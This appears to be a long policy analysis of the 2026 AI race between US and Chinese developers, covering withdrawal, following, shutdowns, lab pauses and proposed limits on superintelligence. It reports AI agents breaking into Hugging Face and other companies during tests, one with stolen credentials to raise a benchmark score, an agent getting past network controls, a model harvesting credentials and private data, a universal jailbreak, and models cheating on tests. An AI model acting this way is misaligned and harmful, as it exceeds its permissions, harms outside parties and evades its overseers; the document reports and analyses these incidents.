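China might not overtake the US even if every American developer slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important gap is the one that would exist if the US slowed down. They distinguish what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the US, including smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

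ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. If American developers held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have about six months less progress to learn from, so the true gap might barely change.

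Limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a developer can give up a large share of its computing power and lose only a little capability. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage in AI computing power at roughly 16 to one, so halving the American total would still leave an advantage of about eight to one.

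The visible gap between American and Chinese models could shrink even if the actual gap did not. In June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a strong Chinese model, while the US government was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The public could compare GLM-5.2 only with the American models already on sale.

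Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* doubts that China will stay a follower. It notes that China leads in electric cars and solar panels and that DeepSeek's founder believes in superintelligence. It also disputes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that safety rules add only 1% to 2% to training costs, because rules also slow down the people who have to work around them. The objection is fair, but the essay doesn't show how much the rules slow people down.

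China's dependence on American models gives much less protection to a developer that steps back alone. If only Anthropic held its models back, Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI's and Google's.

Qian thinks no lead will ever feel large enough. People in Washington said that export controls and measures against distillation would put the US further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. Qian asked them how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, the US could easily keep postponing the slowdown.

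If a Chinese developer took the lead, it might well be less careful. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. But this is evidence only about Moonshot, and xAI, an American developer, had a lower safety score than two Chinese developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. With so many candidates, it is hard to predict which one would lead, let alone how careful it would be.

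### Voluntary caution and selection

The worry about replacement applies to any voluntary precaution that slows a developer down, because developers who take it fall behind those who don't. The faster companies then attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their research further, so reckless developers end up in front. New safety methods could make this worse if they take time and only careful developers adopt them.

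Beliefs can also affect who stays in the race. The developers most worried about a disaster are the most likely to leave, so those who stay will tend to think the danger is small. Some of them may be right, but the group will also include whoever underestimates the danger most.

In 2026, the two companies with the best safety grades also had the most capable models, which doesn't fit this prediction well. Perhaps caution slows developers less than the argument assumes, or these companies have other advantages, such as better researchers or more chips, that make up for the delay.

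The selection argument is also a problem for anyone who wants a careful developer to lead. If caution makes developers fall behind, a careful developer can stay in first place only by becoming less cautious. The argument gives more support to a rule for all developers, which would slow the reckless ones too.

### The case for shutting down

Dickens (2026), in *A frontier AI company should shut down*, proposes that a frontier company close and announce that it doesn't know how to make its technology safe. Another company might still build it. But Dickens doubts that governments would ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars shutting down for this reason. Several developers have said they might slow down if their rivals wouldn't race ahead, and a closure would show them that at least one company was willing to stop.

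He doesn't expect one developer shutting down to solve the problem, but he thinks it is more likely to help than racing while doing some safety research. He also suggests that a company could stop building AI and spend its whole budget on safety research and global coordination until the money ran out.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a small and imperfect test of the signal a developer would send by stepping back. A journalist writing in Fortune (2026) reported that his warning reached her group chat with reporters who don't cover technology, which had never happened before. She also found the warning too vague for the public or regulators to act on. A company could be more specific by publishing its evidence, and its warning would be harder to dismiss because the company would be giving up much more than a job.

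The signal sent by a shutdown would depend on the company's position. If a developer that was losing money or falling behind shut down, people could take its talk of extinction as an excuse for failure. A shutdown would be most convincing if the leader did it, but the leader would also have the most to lose.

Shutting down might also be impossible. A reader commenting on *A frontier AI company should shut down* doubted that shareholders would agree, and asked what would stop rivals from taking the staff and technology or a government from nationalising the company. The reader suggested that a company give itself the option to shut down before it sells shares to the public. Dickens believes Anthropic could legally shut down because it is a public benefit corporation, but that wouldn't make its investors agree.

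Clymer (2025), in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, treats stepping back as something a developer might do later. He plans for an imaginary company, Magma, that is within a few months of the frontier in early 2025. The plan runs until AI replaces Magma's human researchers, the frontier developers pause together for several months, or Magma destroys itself or willingly lets a rival overtake it. Clymer calls the essay an informal summary of a worldview rather than a polished recommendation.

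In Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, the developer Magma doesn't shut down immediately because it doesn't know how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. According to the essay, dramatic attempts to stop everything are most promising if this is very difficult. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead. If the necessary safety work takes four months, its lead covers most of that time, and leaving would waste a real chance. If the work takes five years, the lead covers only 5% of it, and who leads hardly matters unless someone stops the race.

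Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing isn't in anyone's self-interest, even a powerful state's. They say racing increases catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to succeed. They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the losers. In their view, a state that fears a rival might gain such power could reduce that danger through cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, at much lower risk than by racing.

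A reader commenting on Strange Loop Canon argues that winning might not be decisive. A developer could be a million times ahead in capability but only a few months ahead in time, so a rival whose AI improved itself faster could still overtake it. The reader acknowledges that the leader might prevent this by buying up the chips.

Dung and his co-author's argument is more persuasive about states than about companies. A company can make a fortune from a short lead without dominating anyone, so it may still gain from racing. But a state that would rather cooperate still needs some reason to think its rival will too.

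### Following closely behind

A careful developer could also keep building but aim to stay a few months behind the leader. It would keep most of the research benefits of being at the frontier and save effort by using methods others have already proved. By ChinaTalk's figures, following the US saves Chinese developers about seven months. An American company that neither stole secrets nor copied its rivals' models would save less time, but it could use the time it saved to work on safety.

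Income is the biggest difficulty for Chinese AI companies. The six leading ones together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thinks the Chinese industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. Investors can also abandon a follower quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Z.ai's shares fell 40% in two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

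Followers often have to compete on price. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which seven models built an online coffee shop from the same instructions, and most of the sites worked fully. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.35 with a cheap OpenAI model. One American start-up cut its AI spending from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching to a Chinese model for most of its work. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost weren't a problem.

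These companies are a poor guide to how an American follower would do, because they are further behind, have fewer chips and mostly give their best models away. Anthropic is a better example. Although its models were weaker than OpenAI's in 2023, it raised enough money to catch up. But its investors could hope that it would one day lead, and a company that promised never to lead would probably raise less. Such a company would also have to avoid computing contracts that only a leader's income could pay for.

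A follower would also keep some influence, as Anthropic did when other developers adopted safety policies like its own. A leader would have more reason to slow down if it trusted the follower to do the same, but a follower can't slow progress at the frontier by itself.

### A worked example of withdrawal

The basic race model can show when stepping back would help. In an invented example, a careful developer has a capability of 1.0, its two rivals have 0.9 and 0.6, and both rivals have the maximum enmity of 1. Under the rule s = D/e, the careful developer's lead of 0.1 lets it choose a safety level of only 0.1, which leaves a 90% risk of disaster.

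If the careful developer withdraws, the new leader is 0.3 ahead of the remaining rival in capability. It can choose a safety level of 0.3, so the risk falls to 70%, even though the new leader cares less about safety. The withdrawal has to be credible, because a developer that might return with a capability of 1.0 would still put pressure on the new leader.

The new leader may also be worse at safety work. If it gives up the same amount of speed but gets half as much safety in return, its AI works with probability 0.15, so the risk is 85%, still below the 90% risk with the careful developer in front. If it gets less than a third as much safety, the risk is above 90%, and the careful developer should have stayed in front.

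Suppose the careful developer follows with a capability of 0.8. If its enmity is also 1, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead of a determined rival, and the risk goes back up to 90%. If its enmity is 0.2, the new leader could choose a safety level of up to 0.5 without provoking it. The third developer then limits the safety level to 0.3, so the risk is 70%, the same as after a complete withdrawal. The same is true for any enmity up to a third. In the model, a close follower therefore adds no risk if the leader knows that the follower would much rather lose safely than win unsafely.

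Withdrawal helps here because the second developer is far ahead of the third. If the rivals had capabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, the new leader would be only 0.05 ahead and the risk would rise to 95%. With several American developers only months apart in late 2026, the second may not be far ahead of the third.

The example leaves out a developer's influence on others. A developer that withdraws can no longer influence others by how it builds AI, though its departure might persuade a government to act. The example also assumes that everyone knows the risk. A developer that overestimates the danger may give up its lead unnecessarily, and one that underestimates it may never consider leaving.

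Finally, in the example, neither rival gets the departing developer's staff and computing power. If the stronger rival took them and rose to 1.0, its lead would grow to 0.4 and the risk would fall to 60%. If the weaker rival took them and rose to 0.8, that lead would shrink to 0.1 and the risk would return to 90%. If Anthropic closed, SpaceX could take back the chips it now rents to Anthropic and give them to its own developer, xAI, which is behind and has an F for safety.

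## What developers have done with their leads

The case for keeping a careful developer ahead assumes that it will use its lead for safety, but developers have rarely had long leads. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place in turn and held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

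The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but often a company was replacing its own model. A later list by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, names the company behind each record. By that list, first place passed from one company to another only nine times:

| New leader | Took first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
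| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | At least 84 |

OpenAI was in first place for almost three-quarters of this period, including three stretches of about six to seven months. This does not necessarily mean that it was ever six months ahead, because a rival may have followed closely the whole time. A more useful measure is how long one model stayed ahead of everything rival companies had released. By the scores in Epoch's list, GPT-5.2 Pro did so for 126 days from December 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro for 47 days from April 2026.

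Some of these leads are too small to measure. In June 2026, Epoch announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, putting Anthropic on top for the first time since 2024 (ProPakistani, 2026). GPT-5.5 Pro was narrowly ahead again in Epoch's analysis of how long leads last, and Fable 5 was back in front in the September data. The difference was always well within the index's margin of error.

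First place also changed quickly in the autumn on a different index, run by the company Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon displaced Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 then passed Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Carbon's release to 10 November, the day after Fable 5.2's. If that is right, Carbon was never the top-ranked model that customers could buy.

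A developer willing to spend its whole lead on safety would therefore usually have had between a few weeks and about four months. These figures cover only released models, so a developer with a strong unreleased model may have had longer.

### Promises made before the test

OpenAI made its most generous promise in its 2018 Charter, when it had little to lose by keeping it. It said it was worried about a late race to AGI that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

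If rivals believed the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a value-aligned project that was closer to AGI, a careful leader could slow down without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But under the Charter, OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close to AGI it is. By September 2026 such a situation no longer looked remote. Anthropic had led Epoch's index all summer, and Axios reported that OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI. OpenAI kept competing. It could argue that it was closer to AGI than Anthropic was, or that Anthropic wasn't the kind of project described in the Charter.

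In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework stating that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Its reason was that a dangerous release by someone else limits how much its own safeguards can achieve.

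This reasoning is fairly good for misuse. If criminals can already download a model that plans cyberattacks, they lose little when OpenAI's model refuses to help them. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because an AI that escapes from OpenAI adds to the danger from one that has already escaped from another developer.

Anthropic has changed its promises the most. In its September 2023 scaling policy, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them got ahead of its safety procedures. It also promised to define the safeguards for each level of danger before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025, it had not published the detailed warning signs it had promised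 for level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4, but this was less than it had originally promised.

Under version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has a significant lead, until it either has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained or loses that lead. It no longer promises to pause without a significant lead, a change Jared Kaplan justified by pointing to rivals' progress. Anthropic updated the policy again in August, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*.

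The new rule is close to what the basic race model predicts for a leader whose rival hates to lose, since Anthropic will slow down for safety only as far as its lead allows. It probably also describes what the company would do more accurately than the old pledge did. But if an AI model turned out to be dangerous when a rival was only two weeks behind, the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop, and the new one would not. With leads as short as those Epoch reports, such a case could easily arise.

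### Two models kept from the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have held back several models and training runs since 2022:

| Developer and period | What it held back | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 to 2023 | Release of the first Claude | Not wanting to speed up the field | Almost a year |
| Anthropic, February to June 2026 | General release of Claude Mythos | The model's skill at cyberattacks | About four months |
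| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training of its latest models | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent that got around network controls | No fixed end |
| OpenAI, from September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Replaced after seven weeks |
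| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Use of each new frontier model to build later ones | Risks of AI that helps to build AI | 14 days per model |

Anthropic kept the first Claude for its own research until March 2023, so it gave up sales and publicity but continued its research. If an earlier release would have set off the same rush that ChatGPT did, waiting postponed that rush by about eight months. The evidence for Anthropic's motive comes from its own later account, and nobody outside the company could check at the time what model it had or how good the model was.

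OpenAI also had a strong unreleased model that winter. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, after what it described as six months of work to make the model safer. Despite the wait, GPT-4 then led for almost a year, and no developer has had such a comfortable lead since.

Holding back Claude Mythos was the larger sacrifice. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In April, Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for the public because of its skill at attacking computer systems, and had let only selected organisations use it. An unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement.

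In April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was about as capable as Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks, or slightly less so, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users, and it refused fewer of them from vetted customers. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around such refusals in general, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version.

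Anthropic withheld Mythos for four months, but the market lacked a comparable model for only about two of them. Those two months still had some value, since defenders could look for flaws before most attackers had the tools to exploit them. But progress in publicly available models didn't slow down. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the scores of record-setting models since September 2024 that rises 14 points a year. OpenAI set two records while Mythos was off the market, with GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and both were slightly above that line.

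How much Anthropic gave up by delaying Mythos depends on whether it used the model internally. A developer can use a model that customers can't buy to write code and help with experiments. If Anthropic used Mythos this way, it gave up some months of sales at the front of the market but little or no research speed. That would still be a real sacrifice that investors would notice, but it would not slow the part of the race that worries people most, which is using AI to build better AI faster.

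Outsiders could see that Mythos wasn't for sale, and by April they could compare it with GPT-5.5. The length of Anthropic's lead is harder to check. GPT-5.5's release suggests that OpenAI was at most two or three months behind on cyberattacks, and probably less, because OpenAI must have had the model for some time before releasing it. The "several-month" lead Amodei described may refer to a broader set of abilities.

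Even so, Mythos is the best example of a developer using its lead for safety. Anthropic acted because of what the model could do, before anyone had used it to cause a disaster, and a rival closed most of the gap while Anthropic waited.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training because its agents had attacked another company. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible and had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The agents had been trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

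Altman said that a security breach, the first he had felt "viscerally", had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

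Six days after that, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Within days, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", as Axios reported. OpenAI could consistently believe this and release a model it had already tested, but the pause evidently did not prevent a major launch in the same season.

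OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many customers because of the pause either. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, but thezvi still considers it a poor quarter in which the company struggled against OpenAI and others. He attributes this partly to Anthropic's unpopular models and partly to Astra, which impressed people.

The September halt was broader. OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past its network controls and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead connected the halt with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, and both may have contributed.

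On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship, depending on the planned October date.

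OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it to release GPT-6.2. According to TecAdmin's dates, Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2 by then, and Google had released three of its four Gemini 4 models. OpenAI gave up some weeks in which it might have been ahead.

The extra weeks may have made the model safer, since GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests that December. But a model that rarely cheats may still exceed its permissions, and outsiders can't compare GPT-6.2 with the model that OpenAI withheld.

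The attack on Hugging Face is well documented because Hugging Face noticed it independently and METR later investigated. The pauses are less well documented. Outsiders can see that OpenAI never sold GPT-6.1, but only OpenAI knows which training runs it stopped, how many chips stood idle and exactly when it started again.

These pauses are weak evidence that a lead allows a developer to be more cautious. A company in third place would also have had to stop and investigate if its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The shelved model is better evidence, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and could have released the model in the hope that nobody would notice. OpenAI also had Astra on sale, so it still had a competitive product while it withheld the improved one. A developer with a good model already on the market loses less by holding back the next one, and this may be the most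 practical benefit of being near the front.

### The same accidents elsewhere

OpenAI's rivals had similar accidents, according to KTVU. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, in one case by guessing passwords. Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Meta's Muse attacked a company in August after a testing contractor left it connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations.

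Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had reached real computer systems from tests that should have isolated them, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). An outside testing partner had left the internet connection on by mistake. An early version of one model kept trying to solve an impossible task, found a stored password and gained administrator access to someone else's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and read a person's private data. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

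The four developers have very different reputations for safety, yet each let a model attack strangers during a safety test. Anthropic went through its old records soon after OpenAI announced its accident, which suggests that a rival's accident can prompt useful work at other companies. Google took four months to disclose its own accident, and did so only after a reporter asked about it.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

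In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He says no incident prompted this latest delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

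In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a model) and other intellectual property from theft. It listed the delay among the risks to its business because pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, as Hindustan Times reports. Five weeks later, the delay was being presented as an example of leadership, and Amodei gave alignment as a reason alongside security.

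The two accounts don't contradict each other, and Anthropic may have found more to do as it went along. But they make it harder to say how much of the delay is a sacrifice for safety. Everyone has reason to want the weights protected, because thieves who stole them could remove the safeguards. The weights are also the company's most valuable asset, so a developer that cared only about profit might have paused to protect them too.

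Tech Trenches, a harsh critic of Anthropic, accepts that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders can't check the dates, but METR's researchers were inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and may have seen the original schedule.

The evidence about what Anthropic did with the time is better. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it is checking how major new training methods would affect safety and monitoring before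 it uses them. These are Anthropic's figures, but they suggest that it used the delay for safety work, which matters more than the number of weeks.

Anthropic kept selling and improving its existing models in the meantime. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and began trading on the stock market ten days later, after raising $81 billion. Pretraining comes months before a finished product, so delaying the run from November to January will not affect sales until 2027. Anthropic can also use the chips it had set aside for the run, perhaps to serve customers or to train its current models further, in which case it would lose less than six weeks of progress.

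Investors didn't seem to mind the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI. That doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because MSCI added the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, and funds that track those indexes had to buy them. Shareholders might also react very differently to a delay of six months.

No rival announced that it would wait for Anthropic. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and they asked every frontier developer to promise the same. Tech Trenches notes that the statement includes no threshold, date or enforcer. Like the Charter, the statement commits OpenAI to give something up but lets OpenAI decide when.

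### Fourteen days without the newest model

Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to give people some time to find hidden flaws in a new model before it helps build the next one. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a model may pass on such flaws in a form that is "difficult to detect or remediate". Safety work is exempt from the wait, so safety researchers also get a small head start over their colleagues who work on capabilities.

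How much the rule slows Anthropic's capability research depends on how often the company trains a model that advances the frontier, and on how much better each one is at research than the last. If it trained such a model every seven weeks, its capability researchers would be without the best model for two weeks in every seven. They would still have the previous one, so if the new model made them 10% faster, the rule would reduce their output by about 3%.

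Anthropic could easily break the rule without anyone noticing. Amodei calls it an experiment, and in the essay he doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which projects used the model. Anthropic also has to separate safety work from capability work, and much research could count as either. For example, a team that uses the new model to make Claude follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases.

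### Are six weeks a lot?

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because leads are so short, and Epoch's trend supports him. The frontier rises by 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points in six weeks, which is twice Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro in the September data. A leading developer that made no progress for six weeks could easily lose first place.

Six weeks seem less significant given how fast Anthropic is moving. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right and Anthropic stopped all capability work for six weeks of the year, it would still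 make about 77% more progress than in a full year at its earlier speed, or 15% more at the bottom of METR's range.

So the same delay can set Anthropic back considerably, because rivals are close, yet barely affect how much time the world has to prepare. Those rivals keep going, and AI is speeding up work at Anthropic and its rivals alike. This was also true of Mythos. Anthropic probably gave up a good deal through four months of restraint, and the public frontier still advanced on schedule.

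A single developer can gain at most some time in this way for safety work on its own next model. This helps if the next model is the dangerous one and the missing safety work takes weeks. In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether it has done enough. If it hasn't, its policy requires further delay only while it has a significant lead, which it may not have, since OpenAI and Google both released new flagship models in November.

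## Whether leading developers can bring about a limit on all

When a developer slows down alone, its rivals keep going and the world gains little time. Amodei and Altman both say the answer is a standard for every frontier developer. If governments listen mainly to the leading companies, helping to win such a standard could be the best reason for a careful developer to be one of them. In 2026, the leading companies asked for limits several times, and governments had time to respond.

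### From a letter to a draft law

In July, more than 1,300 employees signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for tools to slow AI development. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they wanted governments to back international technical and governance work on these tools. They did not specify who would use the tools or when, which probably made the letter easier for people at rival companies to sign.

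Anthropic's requests became more demanding during the year. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework the company published in June. Under the framework, outside experts would test the most capable models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and a government agency could block or withdraw a model. Amodei compared this to how aviation authorities inspect aircraft.

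In September, Amodei asked for limits on speed as well. His plan had three steps: developers admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on the rate of progress, and democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November, he proposed five principles for an American law, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

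1. Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and they report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and a regulator can block a dangerous one.
3. Embedded evaluators check safety practices from inside, like the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and the regulator can extend the wait.
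5. The regulator can stop developers from training or deploying a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

Only the last two aim directly at speed, and in Gan's model, audits alone leave developers racing as fast as before.

The waiting period might add a lot of time or very little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted for itself "very nearly makes me speechless". He supposes, optimistically, that once AI is fully improving itself, it will go through six more generations of Claude before reaching a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

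But a developer would use its previous model to keep working on the next one during the wait, whereas these totals assume that this work stops. If the new model would make its researchers 10% faster, a 90-day wait delays the developer by about eight days. If it would double their speed, the delay is 45 days. So the rule slows developers more as AI does more of their research, as a speed limit on self-improvement should.

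Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. That is a fair criticism of the waiting period, but the fifth principle could stop a training run altogether, depending on where the regulator sets the thresholds. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that a regulator could judge models case by case, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become.

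UA.News reports that Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies may use to increase capability, but prefers thresholds. A limit on computing power would be closer to the common rule in Gan's model. The regulator also wouldn't have to predict each AI model's dangers, although someone would still have to decide which work counts as capability research.

### OpenAI's proposal

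A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and these limits could rise as safeguards improve. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay Jakub Pachocki published eight days earlier. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. At the first, they would have to show that people can reliably monitor what a model does.

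OpenAI wants to measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Pachocki concedes that developers calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity also misses improvements from later stages of training, so a developer could make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone.

| | Amodei's five principles | OpenAI's statement | White House Accord |
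|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies at or near the frontier | Frontier developers that adopt the standards | Six companies that signed |
| What it measures | Each model's dangers, and whether its safeguards match its capability | Perplexity and other tests, then how well people can monitor the model | Each company's safety controls |
| Who checks | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, plus embedded evaluators | Not specified | An outside auditor and a board committee |
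| What happens on breach | The regulator can block training, internal use or release | Not specified | No legal penalty |

Amodei and OpenAI could combine their proposals. OpenAI proposes a measure but no enforcer, and the enforcer Amodei proposes could use that measure when it sets the thresholds. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei credits OpenAI for its perplexity yardstick.

However, enforcement is the hardest part to postpone. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI complains it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Even with a shared standard, OpenAI wouldn't know this unless someone checked compliance, particularly when developers can hide their newest models. Altman calls the limits "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

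### What governments did

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. Amodei welcomed it but argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

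On the day he signed the Accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. InfoCom reports that he defends lighter rules by warning that China could catch up. The leading companies could get him to endorse safety controls, but not a limit on how fast AI is developed.

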